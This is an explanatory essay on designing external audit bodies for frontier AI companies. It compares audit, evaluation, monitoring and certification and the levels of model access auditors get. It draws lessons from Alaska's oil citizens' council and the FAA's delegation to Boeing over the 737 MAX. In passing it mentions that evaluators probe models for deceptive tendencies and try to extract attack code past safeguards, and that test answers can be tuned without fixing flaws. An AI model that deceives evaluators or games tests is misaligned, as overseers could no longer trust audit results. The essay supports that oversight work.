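# Designing multi-stakeholder external audit bodies for frontier AI developers

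## What an external audit body does and how one is designed

In an external audit of an AI developer, outsiders with access to non-public information check the company's safety claims or practices against a standard. Interest in such audits centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An audit body carries out, commissions or reviews the audits. It can be a private firm, a non-profit, a government agency or a committee with seats for several interest groups, and nobody has settled which of these should check AI companies, or on what terms.

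External audits are needed because a developer that declares a model safe enough to train, use internally or release holds most of the evidence for that judgement, including test results, system logs, safeguard designs and records of who signed off. Some of this evidence ought to stay private. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make biological or nuclear weapons, since those details could help an attacker. Developers therefore will not publish everything, and readers of their public accounts have to take their word for the rest.

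In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report and published two versions of its review. The later version allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR committed to publishing again if the final wording differed in ways that affected its opinions.

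The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' assessments of themselves were unlikely to suffice. A company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. NTIA also observed that internal assessors have better access to the material and, at the time, had more mature methods. Two trade associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, told the agency that a firm forced to publish its self-assessments would look less hard for problems.

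### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and certification

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop users from getting help with cyberattacks.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators would ask the model for working attack code, first with the safeguards on and then, if the developer permits it, with them off, and count how often they got it. The result applies to one version of the system under one set of conditions. A successful break-in proves that the system has a weakness, but there may still be one if the testers did not find a way through in the time they had. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe the worst behaviour found in an evaluation as a lower bound on the worst that the system could do.

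An audit starts from a claim and a standard, which may be a law, good industry practice or the developer's own policy. The auditor of the cyber safeguards would want the evaluation results but also ask whether the tested version is the one customers use, whether some customers have a version with weaker filters, whether a user can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, and whether the company followed its own release procedure. The standard matters because claims can be empty. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the public learns almost nothing when an auditor confirms that a company "thought about safety" before a release. AI still largely lacks agreed standards, and where none exists, NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and method.

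Monitoring means continually checking for changes that would invalidate an earlier conclusion. A developer can loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the auditors leave, without changing the model itself. Monitoring the cyber safeguards might involve running automated test queries against the live service and sending an alert whenever someone changes a setting. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of checks on what is being monitored, with an in-depth governance review once or twice a year, a review at each major release or incident, and continuous checks on the live service.

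Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It adds no evidence of its own, so it is only as reliable as the audit behind it. For the cyber safeguards, a useful certificate would name the model version and the safeguard settings, and state what changes would make it lapse. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that downgrade automatically after a material change, but acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what counts as material.

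Buck, a researcher at Redwood who writes on the forum LessWrong, draws a further distinction, independent of these four, between producing facts and analysing evidence. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produce facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR also analyses evidence when it reviews a developer's own risk report. Buck thinks the skills are different enough that one organisation need not do both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* treat them as one task. He also expects that once the risks are serious, outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. If he is right, much of an audit body's work will be judging evidence supplied by the company it audits, and it will need people who can tell when that evidence is insufficient.

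### What there is to audit

The model is the obvious thing to audit, and until recently auditors examined little else. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments at the end of 2025 and found that most dealt with model capabilities and, increasingly, with tendencies such as deception. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

Auditors assess the safeguards around a model separately from its capabilities, because risk is not a simple sum of the two. A model with alarming capabilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. One that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage once somebody builds it into software that takes many steps on its own. Auditors also examine information security, because a thief who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without any of the company's filters.

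An audit can also cover a company's internal use of its own models. Developers keep research versions and in-house tools, some with wider permissions than anything they sell, and testing the public product does not assess them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot on this subject with several developers, and METR has called for periodic outside assessment of internal use across the industry.

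The company's decision-making is the least technical part of an audit and perhaps the hardest to examine. An auditor would look at who can stop a release, who grants exceptions to the safety policy and whether bad news reaches them. NTIA would ask every audited organisation, among other things, whether the system's reviewers include someone with sufficient power who has no direct part in building or running it.

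Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole company to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and everyone then treats the finding as a verdict on the whole. For example, the flagship product may be under control while a riskier internal version goes unexamined, or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the weights are exposed. For the same reason, they want auditors to see accounts of how the company uses its computing hardware, since a gap in those accounts could point to an undisclosed training run. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but an organisation-wide audit requires far more access than any developer had given when they wrote, and a narrow audit that states its limits plainly is still worth having.

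### How much an auditor can see

Three terms used to describe access come from software testing. The table defines each one for an AI model, using white-box access in its broad sense, and shows what each kind of access would add to a check of the cyber safeguards.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What it adds to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and answers only | Attempts to coax attack code out of the model by prompting |
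| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each answer or some of the model's internal activity | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, training data and code | Attacks calculated from the model's internals, further training to bring out dormant skills, and a search of the data for the source of a problem |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors more than black-box access. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot study the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

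*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents alone do not. This is compatible with the position that a rigorous audit needs more than the minimum. Even black-box access can be unreliable, though. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the testers.

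The terms for access are also less settled than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count weights and internal activity as white-box access, and call access to training data, code and documents "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code in white-box access but typically leaves out training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data too, and uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and settings without any view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access in its glossary but excludes it in an appendix. A contract for "white-box access" therefore guarantees very little unless it lists the items covered.

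Besides access to the model, an auditor also needs information about it and time to work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat these separately, and a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. As an example of short time, they cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, had less than a week to examine before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

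Developers have reason to be cautious about granting access, because answer probabilities alone can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. One compromise, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any analysis on the model through a controlled channel that prevents them from copying the weights.

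### Six questions to ask of any audit body

Six questions cover most of the important differences between bodies that check powerful companies, both in AI and in older industries: who sits on the body, who chooses and pays it, what it can see, what it can publish, what it can compel, and what is known about its results.

An audit body can choose members for their expertise, for the groups they represent, or for a mix of both. Specialists can judge whether a cybersecurity test was any good. A multi-stakeholder body divides its seats among groups with different interests, such as companies, civil society, academics, investors and affected people, which brings in different views on which harms deserve attention. Many of the people qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and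 requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is a notorious example of the risk in letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. The firm earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting before the scandal that brought Enron down. A fee that does not depend on the findings helps, but an auditor may still suspect that its next contract depends on them. Auditors can also depend on developers for things other than money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, but it relies on the companies for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own outside reviewers, which concerns experts whom Reuters cited in an October 2026 story (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).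 Buck remarks that Redwood could survive if developers froze it out. That would not be true of an organisation whose whole work depends on their cooperation.

Besides the access described above, an audit body can see internal documents and interview staff, but it may be able to publish little of what it learns. Many contracts give the company a redaction right, which is the power to remove passages from the auditor's report before publication, and some also require the company's approval to publish. METR's pilot agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* gave the participating companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication. Even an auditor without these restrictions will sometimes have to state a conclusion and withhold the evidence for it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and readers then have to trust the auditor entirely. *Frontier AI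 Auditing* offers a partial remedy, in which the auditor gives the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a shortened version.

An auditor's powers over a company can range from demanding documents to halting a product. Outside evaluators of AI have mostly had neither power, although new laws are beginning to require audits, so they have had to decide how to score a company that doesn't disclose information. Buck points out that if an assessor makes its best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from hiding it. But if the assessor treats nondisclosure as failure, the company can dismiss the score as uninformed. When the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found the rating less credible as a result. Brundage and colleagues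 favor treating nondisclosure as failure, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That seems fair when an auditor has asked for a particular document and been refused, but it is harder to defend when an outsider has only looked on a website and found nothing.

Results are the hardest to establish. A count of published reports shows little more than activity. Better evidence is a problem that outsiders found and the company then fixed, and Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by AISI and its US counterpart that led to such fixes. A comparison with similar companies that had no such audit would be stronger evidence, but it is rarely available. Even financial auditors, who have far more practice than anyone in AI, have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

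### The main structures

Regulated industries offer three basic ways of arranging all this, and two variants have a place in the debate about AI.

A mandatory advisory committee with open membership is required by law. Affected groups, not the audited company, choose their representatives on it. The committee can ask for information and give advice but cannot issue orders. One example is the citizens' council that monitors the oil trade in Prince William Sound, Alaska.

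Under self-monitoring, the company checks its own compliance and reports to a regulator, which can review those checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration has relied on Boeing in this way. This saves the regulator effort and draws on the company's knowledge of its own product, but the checkers are company employees.

In outsourced monitoring, private auditors do the checking under rules that a regulator sets and enforces. Brundage and colleagues favour roughly this division for AI because they doubt governments can recruit and keep enough experts, and because they would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. A private AI auditor that a government licenses or recognises is called an independent verification organisation.

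A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a public regulator. Its members therefore influence both the rules and the checking. FINRA, which oversees stockbroking firms in the United States, is the example people most often propose copying for AI.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for months with access to its internal systems and staff, as six METR employees began to do at Anthropic in 2026. The definition doesn't depend on who appoints the evaluator or who acts on the findings, so a regulator or a self-regulatory organisation could use embedded evaluators just as a company can by inviting them in.

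## A mandatory citizens' council: oil oversight in Prince William Sound

In late 1986 Rick Steiner, a marine conservation professor in Cordova, Alaska, proposed a citizens' advisory group to Alyeska Pipeline Service Company. Alyeska, which belongs to a consortium of oil companies, runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. The company declined the proposal. A state senator then took up the idea, but his bill died in January 1988 after the industry lobbied against it, according to *Stories from a citizens' council* (2015), published by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC), which eventually grew out of Steiner's proposal. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in the Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil.

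After the spill, Alyeska changed its mind. In May 1989 Steiner and another Alaskan visited the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, where a local advisory group oversees the industry. On 17 June fishermen gave oil industry representatives a list of demands that included a citizens' oversight group, and Alyeska's president accepted them the same day. The citizens incorporated their council in December and signed a contract with Alyeska in February 1990. The council therefore already had members and money when Congress legislated for it in the Oil Pollution Act, which became law six months later.

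Congress gave its reasons in the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* (2015). It noted that "many people believe" complacency in the industry and among the officials monitoring it contributed to the spill. The council's documents tend to drop that qualification and say Congress found that complacency was a cause. Congress also found that oversight of American oil terminals had "degenerated into a process of continual mistrust and confrontation", and that trust would develop only if local citizens took part. Fighting complacency can conflict with building trust, because the council has to keep asking questions that the companies would rather not answer.

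### The design in the Act and the design in use

The Act set up programmes in Prince William Sound and in Cook Inlet, a second oil-shipping area in Alaska. It describes one design in detail but allows an alternative, which both councils use.

In the detailed design, a citizens' council advises an association with one member each from the terminal operators, the tanker operators, the state and the federal government. Fishing, aquaculture, Alaska Native, environmental, recreation and tourism groups nominate candidates for six council seats, and the governor of Alaska chooses among them. Seven local governments pick their own representatives. If the association rejects a recommendation or changes it significantly, it must give the council written reasons within five days. Except in an emergency, federal agencies must consult the council before taking substantive action on matters such as the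 terminal's permits.

The Act also allows an existing voluntary group to take the place of the council it describes in detail, on two conditions. Alyeska must contract to fund the group for as long as the pipeline operates, and the President must certify each year that the group fosters the Act's goals and broadly represents the region. The President has delegated this certification to the Coast Guard's parent department. While both conditions hold, the law treats the requirements of the detailed design as satisfied, so on the Act's wording, the five-day rule and the duty to consult apply only if a condition fails. PWSRCAC relies instead on its contract with Alyeska, which it described in early 1990 as setting up a "formal and verifiable process" for making sure that Alyeska seriously considers its advice.

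Neither design requires anyone to follow the advice. Congress made the programmes "advisory only" and barred the bodies that the Act creates from suing anyone, except over a contract.

### Who holds the seats

The council has 19 member organisations. Nine are local governments, five represent Alaska Native communities or corporations, and the rest are a fishermen's association, an aquaculture corporation, the state chamber of commerce, an environmental coalition and a recreational one. According to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), each organisation appoints its own director, who must live in Alaska and serves a two-year term, and the organisation can remove that director at any time. Directors can serve any number of terms. The oil and shipping companies have no seat and no part in choosing directors, though their staff often attend meetings. Government agencies hold non-voting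 seats.

Membership is open in the sense that affected groups choose their own representatives, but an individual can't simply join the board. The board formally votes to seat each new director, and a coalition of seven organisations shares the single environmental seat. The council's membership lists show no separate recreation member between January 2015, when a recreation and tourism association left, and January 2023, when the council created a temporary seat. Members of the public can apply to join five technical committees, and anyone can attend board and committee meetings.

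A board chosen this way may not understand tanker design or corrosion. Amanda Bauer, then the council's president, wrote in 2015 that the citizens involved in the early years were not experts in preventing or cleaning up spills. They taught themselves a good deal, and the council now employs professional staff and hires outside specialists. Its 2025 application lists more than 30 reports from about three years, on subjects including tank inspections, crude oil chemistry and miscommunication between ships' officers. The representatives decide what to investigate, and the specialists do most of the technical work.

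### Money from the company it watches

Most of the council's income comes from Alyeska. According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the payment began at $2 million a year and the two sides renegotiate it every three years. In the 2025 financial year it was about $4.27 million. The contract denies Alyeska "any degree of control over the formation or operation" of the council, though Alyeska may audit the council's compliance with the contract. The council must use other money for anything outside the scope of the contract and the Act.

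The Act protects this income indirectly. If Alyeska stopped paying, the council would no longer qualify as the alternative, and the detailed design would apply again. Under that design, the spill plans that the law requires for the terminal and the tankers stay approved only while the companies fund the association and the council. The Act gives less protection to the size of the budget. It sets a ceiling of $2 million for Prince William Sound, adjusted for inflation, and both sides must agree to anything more. In 2014, Congress replaced Cook Inlet's $1 million ceiling with a $1.4 million minimum.

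The Coast Guard checks the council through certification, reviewing it every year and more thoroughly every third year, when the public may comment. It looks at who is represented, how the council spends its money, whether its science duplicates other work and whether it cooperates with industry and government. One of the fuller reviews, which opened in December 2022, drew 76 comments, all in favour. The latest certificate arrived in June 2026 after a government shutdown delayed it, and runs until 28 February 2027, according to PWSRCAC's *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*. The Coast Guard's *Recertification of Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (2025) records the equivalent approval for the other council, which runs to the end of August 2026.

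This arrangement is awkward because the council also oversees the Coast Guard, which certifies it. PWSRCAC's *History of the Council* describes the Alaskan councils as overseeing both the industry and its government regulators. The Coast Guard could in principle refuse to certify a council that had annoyed it, but citizen oversight would continue because the detailed design would then take effect, with the governor filling six of the seats.

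### What it can see and publish

Donna Schantz, the council's executive director, writes that effective citizen oversight needs "access to company facilities, personnel, and records on the same basis as regulators" (Schantz, in *Citizen oversight anchors the Council's purpose*). Every morning Alyeska sends the council's staff two reports, one on tanker schedules and one on the availability of large response vessels. Alyeska also notifies them whenever a spill occurs, and managers from both organisations meet monthly. Council members often act as evaluators in spill drills. About every five years, the tanker operators provide a sample of crude oil for the council's chemists to analyse.

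In August 2023 a fire broke out near one of the terminal's large storage tanks. The council learned the apparent cause, a malfunction that let oxygen into a hot dryer containing oil residue, and asked Alyeska and the State Fire Marshal's office for the investigation report. More than two years later it had not received a copy from either. Alyeska said the findings should lead to corrective action, but without the report the council couldn't check whether the investigation supported that.

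Alyeska has much less influence over what the council publishes. The council sends draft reports to the company, shippers and regulators for comment, but it treats all its own and its contractors' products as public information and states this in its contractor terms (PWSRCAC's *RFP Copper River Delta and Flats GRS History White Paper*). In 2025 the council released an estimate of the gases that escaped after snow and ice damaged or tore off vents on several crude oil tanks in 2022. Alyeska disagreed with the findings, but by November 2025 it had not specified which parts it thought were wrong, and the report remained public.

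The council's approach to confidential material is less developed, at least on paper. Its public summary of the Alyeska contract says the council has access to facilities but contains no rule for trade secrets or security information. Because the council publishes by default, a company has a reason to withhold any document it considers too sensitive for the public. The council's account does not show that this explains the missing fire report. The arrangement differs from the one common in AI, where auditors may see confidential material but the company can remove passages from what they publish.

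The council can work this way partly because it can observe many of the hazards without the company's files.

| Hazard | What the council can observe for itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution from the terminal and tankers | Traces of oil in mussels, sediment and water | Cooperation with sampling near the terminal |
| Tankers sailing in dangerous conditions | Ships' tracking signals, weather stations and buoys | Details of incidents on board |
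| A poor response to a spill | Crews and equipment during drills | Spill plans and equipment reports |
| Leaks through the liners around storage tanks | Almost nothing, because the liners are buried | Access to the tank area and test results |
| Corrosion of tanks and pipes | Very little | Inspection and maintenance reports |
| Unsafe working practices | What workers choose to tell it | Interviews and internal records |

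Environmental sampling is the council's most independent source of evidence. The council has tested mussels and sediments since 1993, so it can compare new results with a long series of earlier measurements. After about 1,400 gallons of oil leaked from the terminal into the water in April 2020, researchers found that oil levels in mussels had fallen by August but that their gene activity still showed effects. The council could not have learned this from Alyeska's description of the clean-up. For the tanks and working practices, however, the council is in much the same position as an outside auditor of an AI company.

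### Escort tugs: from study to outcome

Some of the council's most important work concerned tugs. After the spill, the oil companies began escorting loaded tankers out of the Sound with tugs, so that a tug could take hold of a ship that lost its engines or steering. The companies, officials and residents still disagreed about how well this and other precautions worked and what further measures would achieve.

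The oil industry, government, local industry and citizens settled on a joint study. *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* recounts that they formed a steering committee and hired one team of consultants, which built a detailed model of the shipping system from computer simulation, data and expert judgement. Because the parties shared the consultants, none of them could dismiss the results as the work of another party's hired experts, though they could still dispute the expert judgements in the model.

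The council helped work out what a good escort system would look like. PWSRCAC's own history of the system gives the council a share of the credit, along with the shipping companies, Alyeska's response service, the Coast Guard and the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. But it attributes the final result to the state regulator, which used its legal authority to compel it. Federal rules added to the state's requirements.

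The system continued to change in 2016, when Alyeska chose a new contractor, which planned five new escort tugs (PWSRCAC's *September 2016 Observer* (2016)). PWSRCAC's *Council Support for Metocean Research Projects* includes Robert Allan Ltd.'s technical review of the proposed designs. It also covers the council's work on a related problem. Tankers may sail in weather too rough for clean-up equipment to work, which makes the tugs more important if a tanker gets into trouble.

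HuffPost's opinion article *Singing Praises of Unsung Heroes* describes how tugs brought a disabled tanker to safety some 20 years after the Exxon Valdez spill. It calls strong citizens' oversight the one key reason the incident did not become another disaster. That gives the council too much credit, since others compelled the escort system, but the episode is decent evidence that the tugs were worth having.

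### Influence without the power to compel

The council more recently took a similar route through government to improve weather monitoring. Loaded tankers may not leave the Sound through Hinchinbrook Entrance when winds exceed 45 knots or seas exceed 15 feet. The Coast Guard checks these conditions mainly with a federal buoy at Seal Rocks, which failed repeatedly starting in December 2023. Council staff helped draft a resolution in the Alaska legislature and testified for it, and the council lobbied Alaska's congressional delegation. The resolution passed in spring 2025, and the buoy was working by June. The timing fits the council's claim that it helped, but the federal agency might have repaired the buoy anyway.

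A dispute over the terminal's storage tanks has gone more slowly. The 14 crude oil tanks stand on liners that are supposed to stop spilled oil from reaching groundwater. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners, and in 2019 the council asked the state regulator to make sure the liners would hold. The liners, which are almost 50 years old, lie under three to five feet of gravel, so the council paid for research on how to test them without digging them up. A report the council released in January 2023 recommended electrical surveys and concluded that Alyeska would need to test at least 20% of the liners to have confidence in the results.

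Alyeska tried the electrical method in July 2024, and the council's experts reviewed the trial. In February 2025 the regulator gave the company more time, requiring it to begin inspections by July 2026 and finish by November 2028. Six months later Alyeska announced that it would flood the liners with water instead. In November 2025, six years after its original request, the council was preparing comments on the new method. The council had identified a possible method and kept the issue under discussion, but it couldn't set a deadline or choose the test.

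The council's clearest effect on Alyeska's behaviour has perhaps been on safety culture. Current and former employees brought the council concerns about the terminal, including some about the damaged tank vents. The council commissioned the lawyer Billie Garde to investigate, and her April 2023 report documented "unacceptable safety risks". Alyeska responded with internal reviews and hired an outside firm to audit safety at the terminal. The council says Alyeska has since dealt with many of the problems, but it still hears concerns from employees and worries about the loss of experienced staff. The case suggests that an outside body with no power to demand testimony can learn a lot if workers trust it enough to come forward.

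Garde's report also prompted Alaska's two senators to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to examine the group of agencies that oversees the pipeline and terminal. In June 2025, the GAO recommended clearer roles for those agencies. The council welcomed this but thought the GAO's report understated the decline in technical oversight, which the council had been raising concerns about for more than 15 years.

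The independent evidence on the council's results is mixed, and much of it is old. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993) found that the two councils had greatly increased citizens' involvement in oversight but had not yet produced the partnership that Congress wanted. Councils and companies mistrusted each other and argued over the design of studies, the release of results and how far a council should campaign for change. GAO found no serious faults in how the councils managed their money. It asked for annual reports to Congress on whether the programmes could serve as a model elsewhere, and notes that the Coast Guard issued one in April 1995.

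George Busenberg studied the council to test whether citizens' bodies become more effective when they have more money and technical help. The council had greater resources than any other in the published research he reviewed, yet it had "uneven success" in getting its policy proposals implemented. This suggests that a bigger budget can't make up for a lack of authority, though the council could hardly have commissioned its technical studies without the money.

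### Objections and replies

Because Alyeska funds the council, the council might go easy on it. The contract and the Act reduce that risk, as does the council's record of publishing reports that embarrass the company. The council does sometimes take the industry's side. When the Coast Guard moved in 2023 to require inspection certificates for boats that tow oil-containment equipment, the council joined Alyeska and others in seeking an exemption for the more than 350 vessels that Alyeska keeps on contract. It argued that the rule would drive many of them out of the programme and weaken spill response. Many of these vessels are fishing boats and a fishermen's association sits on the board, so the members' interests explain the council's position at least as well as its funding does.

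Critics can also accuse the council of being against the industry. Schantz replies that it takes no position on development and only wants oil transport to be as safe as possible, though she accepts that its questions can be uncomfortable. Members whose towns and livelihoods depend on the Sound may give environmental damage more weight than an oil company would, but Congress wanted them involved because they had so much to lose.

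The objection that the council lacks enforcement power is harder to answer. The council can take its case to regulators, legislators and the public, as it did over the tugs and the buoy. That works only while those institutions have the staff and the will to act, which helps explain why the council campaigns against agency budget cuts and for stable funding of the state's spill-prevention programme. If nobody else steps in, the council may get nothing. In 2025 it set aside money to test a whale-detecting camera, which it hoped to buy and install on a tanker the following year, but by that November the shipping companies hadn't agreed to take part.

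The council is slow, but its permanence partly makes up for this. Its contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, so it can pursue problems such as a neglected liner or a weakened regulator long after public attention has moved on. That persistence works better against gradual deterioration than immediate danger. The council needed six years to influence the testing of a liner, so it can't be the only protection against a tank that might fail next month.

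### Why the Gulf of Mexico has no such council

Congress said in 1990 that other major American oil terminals should eventually have similar programmes, but did not require any. A review held by BOEM (1991), the federal bureau for offshore energy, urged the bureau's predecessor to study the Alaskan councils for ideas on involving the public in offshore drilling, but warned of problems in applying the model directly. Steiner proposed a nationwide network in 1994. Proposals for a council in the Gulf of Mexico after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 also failed, and Bauer wrote in 2015 that nobody had successfully copied the council outside southcentral Alaska.

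The Alaskan history suggests why the Gulf has no similar council. Alyeska had agreed to a citizens' group within three months of the spill, and Congress could build on a signed contract with the single company that ran the terminal. The Gulf had no comparable contract. It also has many offshore operators and a long coastline across several states, which makes it harder to decide who should pay and which communities should have seats. These differences probably made a Gulf council harder to establish, but Congress could still have required one. Without a law, the companies had no obligation to fund a permanent critic, and Alyeska's refusal in 1986 suggests they would likely have turned down a voluntary request.

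## Self-monitoring under a regulator: Boeing and the US aviation authority

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has more power than the citizens' council in Alaska, which can only advise. No manufacturer may sell a new aircraft design for use in the United States until the FAA approves it. Yet the FAA leaves most of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The risks of this arrangement became clear in 2018 and 2019, when two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

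### How the FAA delegates

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, under which an authorised company runs a unit of its own employees, known as designees, who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 designees.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the manufacturer has to show that a design meets the safety rules, and somebody acting for the FAA then has to find that it does. Designees take over this second task, so one Boeing engineer might analyse a part and another, acting as a designee, might accept the analysis on the government's behalf. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate, reviews the designees'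 work and issues the type certificate, the document that approves the design. It meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

In practice, the FAA delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

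The designees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and the unit's lead administrator was a Boeing vice-president. Under ODA the company also had more say over who became a designee. In a review for the 2012 fiscal year, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving designees.

### Why a regulator would agree to this

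The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. They could not have done the work of 1,500 designees and would have struggled to match the designees' knowledge of Boeing's products. This gap has widened as aircraft have become more complicated. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for similar reasons.

Delegation also protects commercial secrets, since the people who examine a design most closely already work for the company that owns it. This would appeal to an AI developer worried about showing its methods to outsiders.

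A regulator that delegates because it lacks expertise will also struggle to supervise its delegates. In 2015 the GAO reported that industry wanted more delegation, while unions said the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing designees. They could both be right, because a shortage of government staff makes delegation more useful but also more dangerous.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS and what reached the FAA

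The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

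In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about the test. No rule required Boeing to disclose it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. They warned in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned instead to present it as an addition to the aircraft's existing speed trim system, and a designee agreed. The committee has no evidence that the designee passed this on to the FAA either.

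In December 2015 a designee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

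In 2016 a designee also raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the designee did not report them to the FAA, which certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

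Delegation was only one cause. A mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before, and the crew of its previous flight didn't record how they had overcome the same problem. Boeing was also under pressure to compete with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

However, delegation did affect what the FAA examined. The agency planned to review novel and safety-critical features itself, but it relied heavily on Boeing to identify them. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, and Boeing had played down its novelty. A regulator will struggle to pick out the riskiest items for its own review if the company makes them look routine.

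The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model. An auditor who checked only for compliance with that process could therefore have passed the 737 MAX.

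It is harder to say whether the FAA's own engineers would have caught the problem. Batteries on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, caught fire in 2013. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment. Reviewing MCAS more directly would have given the agency a better chance of catching the problem, but it could still have missed it.

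### When self-monitoring fails

Employees who check their own company need to be able to report problems without damaging their careers. In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its designees, the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and does not establish how often pressure changed a decision, but the figures are still alarming for people in that role. Outsiders saw them only because a whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee.

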